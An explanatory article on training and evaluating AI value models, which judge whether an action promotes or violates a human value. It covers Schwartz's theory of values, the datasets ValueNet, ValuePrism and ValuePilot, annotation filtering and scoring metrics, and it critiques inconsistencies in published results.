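# Training models to judge whether an action reflects a human value

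## The task and the concepts it uses

A value model is a computer program that takes a short description of an action and the name of a human value, such as honesty or security, and judges whether the action promotes the value, goes against it, or has nothing to do with it. Researchers build value models from language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and train and test them on scenarios (short texts, often a single sentence) that people or other models have already labelled.

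*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the model Kaleido, splits the judgement into relevance and valence. Relevance is whether a value bears on the scenario at all, and valence is whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. In the paper's example, "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combines relevance and valence into one number, the utility label, which is +1 if the scenario promotes the value, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if it is unrelated. A single number is simpler to train on, but it leaves no label for a value that both supports and opposes the action.

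One use of such models is to score text. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a language model rates each generated response from 1 to 6 on 19 values, and the researchers compare the ratings with a user's profile. The scores can also serve as a reward when developers train another model, as Qiu and colleagues did with a chatbot. An autonomous agent could use the scores to compare its options. In *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text*, De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski (2026) argue that before acting, an agent needs to identify which values each available action promotes or demotes. They give the example of a buyer who chooses a cleaner, more expensive car over a cheap, polluting one.

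### Value, verdict and choice

A value model judges only whether the lie serves the friend's well-being. Whether the lie is right and whether this particular person would tell it are separate questions, though the three are easy to confuse.

Judging whether an action reflects a value is different from judging whether it is right or whether one would do it. Someone can agree that a lie serves a friend and still think it wrong, or think it harmless and still never tell it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) defines its task for large language models (LLMs) as naming the value that a text expresses, regardless of the model's own preference and of whether the situation is morally acceptable. A moral verdict on the lie would also require a way to weigh honesty against the friend's feelings, which separate value labels do not provide.

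Predicting a person's choice requires knowing how important each value is to them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes action as the outcome of a trade-off among competing values, where a value has influence if the context makes it relevant and the person finds it important. Two friends could therefore agree on every label for the lie and still act differently. Even a complete list of someone's priorities would not be enough to predict their choice. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) summarises psychological research showing that values affect behaviour indirectly, through what people notice and how they feel about it. The utility label also depends on what a person values. Qiu and colleagues describe an action with higher utility as more desirable to people who appreciate the value in question, so the label does not indicate whether anyone else should want the action.

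The task itself has a smaller ambiguity, because a text can express a value without supporting it. In an example from De la Cruz and colleagues, the writer once wanted to climb the corporate ladder but now cares more about fulfilment than titles. The text clearly involves achievement, but the writer is turning away from it. Their system therefore identifies the values a text involves, then rates the text's support for or resistance to each one. Chetvergov and colleagues ask only which value is expressed, not whether the text supports or opposes it, so a good result on their task does not show that a model can tell promoting a value from violating it. A text can also name a value without reflecting it. Under the rating instructions in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, the word "benevolence" in a response does not count unless the recommended behaviour reflects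 that value.

### Schwartz's ten values

Kaleido accepts any value a user can put into words. Many researchers prefer a short fixed list, and Schwartz's is a common choice. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from what people need as biological organisms, the demands of coordinating with others, and what groups need to survive.

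The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first. The right-hand column gives the narrower values from a later version, which has 19. The definitions are condensed from Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

| Group | Value | Defining goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
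| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Not divided |
| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
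| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Not divided |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The farther apart two values are on the circle, the more their motives differ. Achievement is next to power because personal success tends to strengthen a person's position over others, and opposite benevolence because pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. The four groups form two opposed pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Hedonism has elements of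 both openness and self-enhancement. Qiu and colleagues count it as self-enhancement and Chetvergov and colleagues count it as openness, so the two papers' totals for these groups are not directly comparable.

The borders between values are softer than a list of ten names suggests. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, compare the circle to the continuous circle of colours and call the division into ten "an arbitrary convenience". People's own questionnaire answers bear this out. Schwartz compared four questionnaires by the share of survey samples in which all ten values came out as distinct, and found 30% for one, 44% for another and about 80% for the remaining two. (One of those two had the advantage of large samples from relatively developed countries, where values separate more easily.)

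*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle more finely, into 19 values. The additions include humility and face (protecting one's public image), neither of which is in the table. Finer divisions can matter for prediction. The paper cites research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the security of society strongly predicted seeing immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

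Two pairs of neighbouring values are especially hard to tell apart. Conformity and tradition both involve subordinating oneself to outside expectations, but conformity concerns the expectations of parents, teachers and bosses, which may change, whereas tradition concerns religious and cultural customs. Benevolence and universalism both aim at other people's welfare, but benevolence is limited to one's own circle while universalism covers everyone. A one-sentence scenario often leaves out the detail needed to choose between the two values in a pair. For example, "Giving food to a hungry man" could reflect benevolence or universalism, depending on who the man is.

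The lie to the friend is hard to label for a different reason. The description of benevolence that Qiu and colleagues reprint from Schwartz includes both "honest" and "true friendship", so benevolence covers both of the values that conflict in Kaleido's example. An annotator who has to give a single label under benevolence must decide which part of the definition to apply. The 19-value list separates the two again, into caring, which supports the lie, and dependability, which means being trustworthy and counts against it. Conformity probably supports the lie too, since it covers restraint from upsetting people.

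Models also confuse adjacent values. Chetvergov and colleagues gave 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, to 20 models with reliable output. The models ranked the reference value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of errors they chose an adjacent value, compared with 24.4% in a simulation that shuffled each model's mistakes but kept its overall preference for particular labels. The confusion was mostly in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. They labelled 13.7% of tradition texts as conformity, and 2.3% of conformity texts as tradition.

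The reference labels call for some caution because they came from agreement between two other models. However, two human annotators independently confirmed 611 of the 1,000 labels, and the same directional errors appeared in that subset. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) gives weaker but compatible evidence from a classifier for 19 values. How often the classifier confused two values was barely correlated with their distance on the circle (−0.10), because common values were involved in many errors regardless of their position. The concentration of errors among neighbouring values appeared only after correcting for how common each value was.

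### Training and scoring a value model

To pre-train a language model, developers set its internal numbers, called weights, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset made for one purpose. Here each example consists of a scenario, a value and the correct label, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. Chetvergov and colleagues, like de la Cruz and colleagues, skip fine-tuning and put the question to an existing model in a written instruction, called a prompt.

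Researchers who fine-tune a model keep some labelled examples out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has effectively memorised. Qiu and colleagues used 75% of their scenarios for training, 15% for validation (normally used to choose settings) and 10% for the final test. Sorensen and colleagues split their data by situation, keeping all examples of a situation in the same set. Otherwise, a model might be trained on the lie paired with honesty and then tested on the same lie paired with the friend's well-being.

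The next table uses invented numbers. It sorts 100 test scenarios, all judged against the same value, by the label people gave and the label a model returned.

| Invented example | Model: +1 | Model: 0 | Model: −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: +1 (promotes) | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| People: 0 (unrelated) | 12 | 50 | 8 | 70 |
| People: −1 (goes against) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 58 | 17 | 100 |

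Accuracy is the share of all scenarios where the two labels match: 12 + 50 + 7, or 69%. Precision and recall look at one label at a time. The model returned −1 for 17 scenarios and was right about 7 of them, so its precision on that label is 7/17, or 0.41. People gave −1 to 10 scenarios and the model found 7, so its recall is 0.70. F1 combines precision P and recall R in their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

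which stays low if either one is low. For −1 it comes to 0.52, for +1 to 0.53 and for 0 to 0.78. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.61.

A model that ignores the text and always returns 0 has an accuracy of 70%, one point higher than the previous model. Its F1 is 0.82 on the label 0 and zero on the other two, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.27. It would rank first on accuracy alone, even though it never identifies an action that violates a value.

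Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels before computing precision and recall, so common labels count for more. Models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. In the tests by de la Cruz and colleagues, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout had almost the same micro-F1, 0.32 and 0.33, but Qwen3 had a precision of 39.1% and a recall of 27.5%, while Llama 4 Scout had 24.8% and 48.1%. Qwen3 would therefore be the better choice for avoiding false alarms, and Llama 4 Scout for avoiding misses.

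Some value models return a number between −1 and +1 instead of a label. Mean squared error then measures how far the outputs ŷ lie from the labels y over n scenarios:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)².

Lower mean squared error is better. Squaring makes a complete reversal, +1 for −1, count four times as much as a miss by one step. In the invented example, the model in the table has an error of 0.40 and the model that always returns 0 has an error of 0.30. So mean squared error does not identify the useless model either, because an answer of 0 can never be more than one step wrong.

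Kappa does expose it. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance would produce given how often each side uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The model that always returns 0 gets a kappa of 0, and the model in the table gets 0.41. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between people, and Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two annotators. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the two annotators of a text chose the same value 62.4% of the time. With ten values used about equally often, they would agree by chance about 10% of the time, and (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90 gives the reported kappa of 0.58.

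These definitions also make it possible to check published results. Qiu and colleagues report their highest accuracy, 0.67, for a model called BART, whose F1 on the label −1 is 0.00. That looks like the invented case, a model that scores well while missing every violation, but BART's figures and those of fastText, a simpler model in the same comparison, cannot both come from the same test labels. Accuracy always equals the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each label is. BART's recalls fit its accuracy only if at most about a fifth of the test scenarios carry −1, while fastText's fit only if at least two fifths do. A slip in how the program numbered BART's classes might explain the mismatch, but until this is resolved, BART's 0.67 is a poor basis for ranking the models.

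## How scenarios are collected and labelled

People or language models can write the scenarios for a dataset, and either can label them. Qiu and colleagues had people write the scenarios for ValueNet and other people label them. For ValuePrism, the dataset behind Kaleido, Sorensen and colleagues took situations that people had written and used the language model GPT-4 to name the values. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 for both tasks and had people discard the bad results.

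| | ValueNet | ValuePrism | ValuePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the scenarios | People | People | GPT-4 |
| Source of the labels | Four workers per scenario | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Values | Schwartz's ten | Any value, right or duty | Six chosen by the researchers |
| Form of the label | +1, 0 or −1 | Supports, opposes or depends | Any number from −1 to +1 |
| Human check | Agreement among the workers | Three people per item, on a 10% sample | Four reviewers, on everything |
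| Final size | 21,374 scenarios | 31,000 situations, 218,000 labelled items | 11,938 scenarios, 100,255 actions |

### Finding scenarios by keyword

Most everyday text has little to do with any particular value, so labelling random text mostly produces the label "unrelated". Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) ruled out labelling random Reddit posts for this reason in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by searching Social Chemistry 101, an earlier collection of everyday situations and the social norms people apply to them, for situations that contained a keyword for one of the ten values.

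The researchers took some keywords from Schwartz's own descriptions, which for benevolence include "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving". They looked up words that people associate with these in Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and took the rest from GloVe, a set of numerical word representations in which words with similar uses lie close together. People checked the list. Before matching, the researchers reduced words to their base forms, so that "forgives" would match "forgiving".

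Collecting scenarios by keyword search limits what a model can learn. "Giving food to a hungry man" contains none of the words in Schwartz's description of benevolence, so the search would find it only if it happened to match an associated word. A model trained on the results therefore sees few scenarios that reflect a value without using its vocabulary. The model can also come to rely on particular keywords. If workers label nearly every scenario containing "forgive" as +1, a model can do well by spotting the word, but it will then mislabel scenarios in which someone only pretends to forgive.

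Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, provide some indirect evidence about how well keywords can identify values in text. They reduced ValueNet's labels to relevant (+1 or −1) and not relevant (0), and compared several methods on ValueNet and on ValueArg, a collection of arguments that people had labelled with values. One method used a published dictionary of value words, different from Qiu and colleagues' keywords. Another used BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned on one dataset or the other.

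| Macro-F1 for relevance | Tested on ValueNet | Tested on ValueArg |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "relevant" | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Word list | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| BERT trained on ValueNet | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| BERT trained on ValueArg | 0.46 | 0.76 |

On ValueNet, the word list barely beats a program that always answers "relevant". That makes sense because the scenarios were found by keyword search, so even the unrelated ones contain value words. BERT reaches 0.66, so it must have learned more than whether a value word is present. But on ValueArg, the ValueNet-trained BERT does worse than the word list.

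This doesn't prove that BERT had learned keywords, because arguments differ from one-sentence descriptions of actions in many ways, and the model trained on ValueArg did just as badly when tested on ValueNet. A more direct test would replace the keywords in ValueNet's test scenarios with neutral paraphrases and measure how much the scores fall.

Borenstein and colleagues chose texts with a model, which can find texts that a keyword list would miss. They ran a relevance classifier over 10,000 Reddit posts and 10,000 comments. For each value, they then picked texts with high, medium and low predicted relevance for people to rank. However, the classifier was trained on ValueNet and ValueArg, so it may share their limitations. For their test of valence, they sampled only texts with high predicted relevance, so annotators never saw relevant texts that the classifier had missed.

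### How workers labelled ValueNet

Qiu and colleagues hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question paired one scenario with one value, and the worker answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated", recorded as +1, −1 or 0. The definition of the value stayed on the screen throughout. Workers first saw three examples with correct answers and had to get a practice question right. They then answered ten questions, two of which were hidden checks. Two doctoral students had prepared the checks by labelling a small set of scenarios and keeping the 100 on which they agreed.

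On the project page, Qiu and colleagues describe three rounds of labelling followed by filtering. Of 681 workers, 443 passed the qualification test. Such a test removes people who click at random, as intended, but it also removes careful people who read a value differently from the two students. Some of the agreement among the remaining workers may therefore come from the selection.

Asking about one value at a time means that the worker needs to keep only one definition in mind. A label of 0 also shows that somebody considered the value and found it irrelevant. But the dataset leaves out most of the other values in a scenario, which is probably a lot of information. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), which allows several values per text, 94% of the arguments have at least two. Arguments may well invoke more values than short scenarios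 do, but the lie to protect a friend's feelings already involves at least two. A scenario that the keyword search found for benevolence can have a benevolence label and no security label, which doesn't mean that security is irrelevant to it. Researchers therefore can't use ValueNet to test whether a model finds every value that an action involves.

Four workers labelled each scenario. Their agreement was 64.9%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.48. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would have produced:

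p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.649 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.325.

Workers would agree by chance about a third of the time, and their agreement above chance was just under half of the maximum possible. Chance agreement is exactly a third if workers use each of the three labels equally often, since 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. This is the lowest chance agreement possible under Fleiss' kappa with three labels, so 0.325 is slightly too low, mostly because of rounding.

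### The agreement filter

Qiu and colleagues wanted commonly agreed attitudes, so they kept a scenario only if at least three of the four workers gave it the same label. They removed scenarios on which the workers split 2–2 or 2–1–1.

The filter would pass a third of scenarios even if all four workers chose among the three labels completely at random. For any one label, the probability that exactly three workers choose it is 4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) = 8/81, and the probability that all four do is 1/81. Adding these and multiplying by three labels gives 27/81, or one third. Real workers were much better than random, and most of the surviving labels are presumably sound, but a 3–1 vote on a difficult scenario is weak evidence that the label is correct.

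It is unclear how many scenarios the filter removed, because Qiu and colleagues give 21,374 both as the number of scenarios they took from Social Chemistry 101 and as the size of the finished dataset. The 64.9% may be the share of worker pairs who agreed, which is the quantity Fleiss' kappa uses. On that measure, a 4–0 vote counts as full agreement, a 3–1 vote as one half, a 2–2 vote as one third and a 2–1–1 vote as one sixth. If so, the filter could have removed anywhere from none to just over half of the scenarios.

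The removed scenarios are the ones on which people disagree. The lie to protect a friend's feelings, which is hard to label under benevolence, would probably be among them. Because Qiu and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it, contested scenarios are missing from both the training and test sets. Published accuracy on ValueNet therefore measures how well a model labels cases where people mostly agree. In use, a model will also label contested cases, though it wasn't trained or tested on them. The workers' 64.9% can't serve as a human benchmark for the models, because it includes the scenarios that were later removed.

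Some researchers settle disagreements instead of deleting them. For *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, two annotators judge each item, and value experts decide where they differ. In the valence test by Borenstein and colleagues, two annotators labelled 200 Reddit texts with a kappa of 0.47, almost the same as ValueNet's, then discussed their disagreements until every text had a label. This keeps hard cases in the test set, which is an improvement if the model will encounter such cases. But the final label can depend on who argued better, and it doesn't show that the annotators first disagreed.

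Keeping the separate labels avoids both problems. *Data and Code for Manuscript Predicting How Social Situations Affect Personal Values* (2022) contains 283 everyday situations, each labelled as promoting, demoting or not affecting "enjoyment of life". Both the people who described the situations and outside annotators gave labels, so researchers can compare them. The collection is small and covers only one value. Collecting several opinions for ten values would cost far more.

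### The labels that remain in ValueNet

The finished dataset has 16,030 scenarios for training, 3,206 for validation and 2,138 for testing. They average about 12 words or word pieces each. Benevolence has more scenarios than any other value. Qiu and colleagues later released a balanced version with fewer benevolence scenarios.

The published model scores make it possible to work out the mix of labels in the test set. Multiplying a model's recall on a label by the share of scenarios with that label gives the share it got right. Dividing this by its precision gives how often it returned the label, and these frequencies must add up to 100%. Together with the model's accuracy, that is enough to solve for the three shares. For fastText, BERT and two other models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the answer is close to 48% for −1, 34% for 0 and 18% for +1. (BART is the exception, for the reasons given earlier.)

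The comparison by van der Meer and colleagues fits this estimate. If two thirds of the labels are +1 or −1, a program that always answers "relevant" has an F1 of 0.80 on relevant scenarios and 0 on the others. The average is 0.40, as they report.

By this estimate, fewer than 400 test scenarios carry the label +1, or about 40 per value on average. That is a small sample for judging how well a model recognises actions that promote a particular value. The chance agreement of about a third also suggests that the labels were more evenly mixed before filtering. Workers may have agreed more readily that an action violates a value than that it promotes one, so the filter removed more of the +1 cases. Or the researchers may have averaged kappa in a way that hides the imbalance. Deciding between these explanations would require the label counts from before filtering.

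### ValuePrism: a model labels and people check

Sorensen and colleagues began with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. They used the language model Flan-T5 to remove badly formed, irrelevant and low-quality entries. Toxic and sexually explicit situations were overrepresented, so they cut these to 5% of the data, which also made the wording more varied. About 31,000 situations remained. One example in the paper is "Gambling with my boss". Because visitors chose what to ask Delphi, the situations may not resemble what people ordinarily do.

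For each situation, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to list the relevant values, rights and duties, explain each one and state its valence. They defined a value as a good or ideal that people pursue, a right as a claim that someone has against others, and a duty as an obligation. GPT-4 produced 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, about seven items per situation. The values share only 4,200 distinct names, so on average each name appears 23 times, while each of the 12,800 distinct duties appears between five and six times.

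This design keeps information that ValueNet tends to lose, because one situation can have values on both sides and a value that could go either way has its own label. However, it has no human-made equivalent of ValueNet's 0 label. Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 to list relevant values for each situation, and made the irrelevant examples by pairing situations with values listed for other situations.

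To check quality, the researchers had three Mechanical Turk workers review each item in 10% of the data. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and all three accepted the valence in 87% of cases. These percentages are much higher than ValueNet's 64.9%, but they measure an easier task. ValueNet's workers had to produce a label on their own, while ValuePrism's saw GPT-4's answer with an explanation and only had to judge whether it was acceptable. For example, someone who would have called honesty the main issue may still accept that "respect" is relevant.

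*VIAS* (2026) reports a much smaller check, in which two people judged whether the value assigned to a generated scenario was relevant to its central decision. One approved 17 of 20 scenarios and the other 16, but they disagreed on five. With approval rates of 85% and 80%, they would agree 71% of the time by chance (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20). They agreed 75% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.14. Twenty items are too few to conclude much about that dataset, and unanimous approval by three people is a stronger result. But in any check where nearly everything passes, the evidence that annotators recognise the same bad items comes mostly from the few rejections, not the overall percentage.

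Sorensen and colleagues also asked workers to add any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, and workers did so only 0.35% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the lists are nearly complete. That may be part of the reason, but thinking of a missing value also takes effort, and workers who have just read a plausible list have little reason to make that effort.

The check covered only a sample, so the other 90% of the labels stand as GPT-4 gave them. When Kaleido predicts valence on the test set, its answer counts as correct if it matches GPT-4's. If GPT-4 wrongly states that loyalty supports some action, a model that corrects the mistake is marked wrong. The test score can therefore measure how closely a small model imitates GPT-4, but not whether it improves on GPT-4. To address this, Sorensen and colleagues also have people compare the two models' outputs directly.

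### ValuePilot: a model writes the scenarios too

Luo and colleagues chose six values (curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness) and had GPT-4 write household scenarios around sets of them. The prompt told GPT-4 not to name the values, because the researchers thought naming them would make them too easy to recognise. To evoke security and curiosity, for example, GPT-4 might describe a choice between a familiar, safe option and an unfamiliar one. Leaving out the names addresses the keyword problem in ValueNet but may not remove it entirely. If GPT-4 usually evokes curiosity with something unfamiliar, a model could still rely on "unfamiliar" as a keyword.

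GPT-4 next wrote ten possible actions for the main character in each scenario and scored each action from −1 to +1 on the values in question. A hazardous choice, for instance, would score near −1 on security. A continuous score can separate a slight risk from a grave one, which ValueNet's three labels can't do. But such precise scores are hard to verify, since no obvious fact makes an action +0.6 for intimacy rather than +0.4. Neutral and irrelevant actions both score near 0.

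In a separate session, without the original prompt, GPT-4 then identified the values in each scenario and its actions. Luo and colleagues discarded samples where the answer differed from the intended set. This removes samples where GPT-4 didn't follow its instructions, but not those where it misinterpreted a value the same way both times. The check also favours textbook examples, because GPT-4 is more likely to interpret a subtle scenario differently the second time. ValueNet's agreement filter has the same effect, but here both answers come from the same model. The check tests only whether the intended values are present, so an action with the right value and the wrong sign would pass.

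That left the human reviewers, a team of four with backgrounds in AI and psychology, to check the signs and sizes of the scores. They also checked realism, coherence, diversity and the match with the values, and removed implausible actions and inconsistent labels. The final dataset has about 8.4 actions per scenario, so if every scenario started with ten, about 16% of the actions in the surviving scenarios had been removed. Even if only one reviewer read each action, each person would have had to read more than 25,000, so the reviewers were probably better at catching absurd actions than at correcting a score of 0.6 that should have been 0.3.

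The tests also treat GPT-4's scores as the correct answers. Luo and colleagues trained a network on the dataset and measured how often its scores came within 0.2 of the dataset's. The network's scores were that close 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the general models they compared. Unlike the general models, the network was trained on thousands of examples of how GPT-4 uses the scale. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore come from learning GPT-4's scoring habits, and the test can't separate that from a better grasp of values.

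### Newer ways to generate scenarios

New scenarios can also be made by paraphrasing existing ones. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) builds its DAISY dataset from 1,194 scenarios in six existing collections, paraphrasing them to bring out particular values. After human validation, the dataset has 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. Since each original yields about four of these on average, anyone who trains a model on such data should keep scenarios from the same original in the same split, as Sorensen and colleagues do by splitting their data by situation.

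Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *ROBOT VALUES*, changed how the labels are produced. Their dataset presents decisions for a household robot, such as whether to mop up spilled water or attend to a woman crying beside it. To vary the households, they gave language models details of real survey respondents from 64 countries, along with a room and a time of day. The models wrote a scenario and 17 candidate actions, each built around a different value. For each person the decision would affect, a model then wrote a first-person reaction to every action, with a stance for or against it. Finally, a model used those reactions to name the value that each action puts first.

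Deriving labels from people's reactions is meant to tie each label to somebody's concerns in that situation. The labels are specific, for example "gentle deference to support elderly independence", and another model maps them to Schwartz's ten values. But the affected people are fictional, and language models wrote their reactions. Han and colleagues used five models from three families to keep any one model's preferences from dominating, but this doesn't correct for preferences the models share. The labels also record only the value each action prioritises, so a model could learn from them which value an action serves but not which values it violates.

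At each stage, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked the results against yes-or-no criteria, and each sample had to pass all of them. The researchers had dropped an earlier five-point scale because the model gave a 4 or 5 in more than 85% of cases. After these checks, one author spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining images that accompany the scenarios. Of 16,000 candidate scenarios, 8,707 were kept, with 59,612 actions.

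Two of the authors also audited the automatic checks by labelling samples themselves. The check on value labels reached a mean F1 of 0.98 against their judgement, the highest of the four stages. However, they treated "pass" as the positive class, so if 96% of the value labels were good, a check that passed everything would also score 0.98. Measuring how well the check catches wrong labels would require its recall on the labels that the two authors rejected.

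## How a model turns a scenario and a value into a score

To judge whether "Giving food to a hungry man" reflects benevolence, a model needs both the sentence and the value as input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Qiu and colleagues defined an extra token for each of the ten values. The input for this example is a standard opening token, the token for benevolence and then the sentence.

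An encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, processes the whole input together, so its representation of "hungry" can depend on the value. A small final layer, the regression head, converts the result into one score between −1 and +1. The researchers get all ten scores by running ten copies of the scenario, each with a different value token. The scores link "I miss mom" to benevolence, and "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" to power and conformity. "I forgot how to be happy" got weak scores overall, which Qiu and colleagues took as a sign that the model still distinguished poorly between values.

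One reason may be that the value token comes without a definition. The model has to learn the token's meaning from labelled examples, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers were shown the definition of benevolence. Most scenarios also have a label for only one value, so training provides little information on how security, for example, applies to the kind of scenario found with the benevolence keywords.

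Qiu and colleagues trained three models to minimise mean squared error: BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same design but more pre-training. Each model went through the training data 40 times. The paper names a sigmoid as the function that keeps scores between −1 and +1, but the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

only produces numbers between 0 and 1. Without some adjustment, no score could ever round to −1, yet BERT finds 74% of the scenarios with that label. The researchers must have rescaled either the output or the labels, though they don't explain how. One simple option is 2σ(x) − 1, which has the right range.

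### What rounding does to uncertain cases

The regression models return numbers such as 0.25, which Qiu and colleagues round to the nearest label before computing accuracy. This rounding is a problem when the text leaves the label uncertain.

Suppose that a scenario has a 55% chance of carrying the label +1, a 15% chance of 0 and a 30% chance of −1. The expected squared error of a score s is

0.55(s − 1)² + 0.15s² + 0.30(s + 1)² = s² − 0.5s + 0.85,

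which is smallest at s = 0.25. In general, the best score under squared error is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. A well-trained model should therefore return 0.25 here, which rounds to "unrelated", the least likely of the three labels.

A score rounds to +1 only if the probability of +1 exceeds that of −1 by at least 0.5. This requires at least a 50% chance of +1 when −1 has zero probability, and at least a 75% chance when 0 has zero probability. A model that returned the most likely label would already answer +1 in the example, where +1 has a 55% chance.

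BERT's results fit this pattern. When BERT returns +1, it is right 71% of the time, but it finds only 39% of the scenarios labelled +1. The mix of labels lowers this recall further. By the estimate given earlier, about 48% of the test scenarios are labelled −1, 34% are labelled 0 and 18% are labelled +1. If the text gave no information, the best score would be 0.18 − 0.48 = −0.30, so uncertainty pulls scores away from +1 and towards −1. BERT finds a larger share of the scenarios labelled −1, 74%.

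But rounding is probably not the whole explanation. FastText, which chooses a label directly, also finds only 35% of the +1 scenarios, and this may be simply because that label is rare.

An advantage of the same mechanism is that regression models rarely confuse violating a value with reflecting it. By a rough estimate from the published precision and recall figures, the correct label and BERT's answer are both nonzero in about 44% of test scenarios, and both nonzero and equal in about 43%. BERT therefore reverses the sign in only 1% or 2% of scenarios, compared with about 6% for fastText. In nearly all of its mistakes, BERT calls a relevant value unrelated or an unrelated value relevant.

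Whether this is a good trade depends on how the model is used. A developer who wants to find every action that promotes a value could lower the cut-off from 0.5 to, say, 0.3, after checking how many false alarms this causes on the validation scenarios. Qiu and colleagues used the same cut-off throughout.

### Results on the original ValueNet

The table gives the results that Qiu and colleagues published for the original dataset in 2022.

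| Model | Accuracy | F1 on −1 | F1 on 0 | F1 on +1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| BART | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Given the estimated label shares, a program that always returned −1 would have an accuracy of 48%. BERT's accuracy is 13 points higher, and its kappa is about 0.36. FastText is only three points behind BERT, although it represents a text roughly as an average of its words and has none of BERT's pre-training. Individual words therefore seem to account for much of what these models can predict on ValueNet.

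Qiu and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the language models. That is fair for BERT and DistilBERT, since chance variation in a test of 2,138 scenarios is about two points either way. RoBERTa's six-point gap is larger, but results also vary between training runs, and the table gives only one figure per model.

The models' mean squared errors are hard to compare because some models return whole-number labels and others return fractional scores. When a model returns whole-number labels, each mistake adds at least 1 to the total squared error, so the mean can't be lower than the share of mistakes. RoBERTa gets 45% of scenarios wrong but has a mean squared error of 0.41, so the researchers must have used its unrounded scores. FastText and BART return whole-number labels, so part of BERT's advantage over them on this measure comes from being able to return a score such as 0.25 when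 the label is uncertain. Even a program that returned −0.30 for every scenario would have an error of about 0.57, lower than fastText's 0.66.

### The problem with BART's results

Qiu and colleagues trained BART to choose among three labels to see whether a different loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, would help. BART gives each label a probability, and its loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss depends only on p, so it treats 0 and −1 as equally wrong when the answer is +1. BART's output also needs no rounding, because the model can return its most likely label.

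The researchers attribute BART's high accuracy to this training, but the reported accuracy of 0.67 doesn't fit BART's other figures. Its recalls of 0.00 on −1, 0.83 on 0 and 0.49 on +1, weighted by the estimated label shares, would give an accuracy of only about 0.37.

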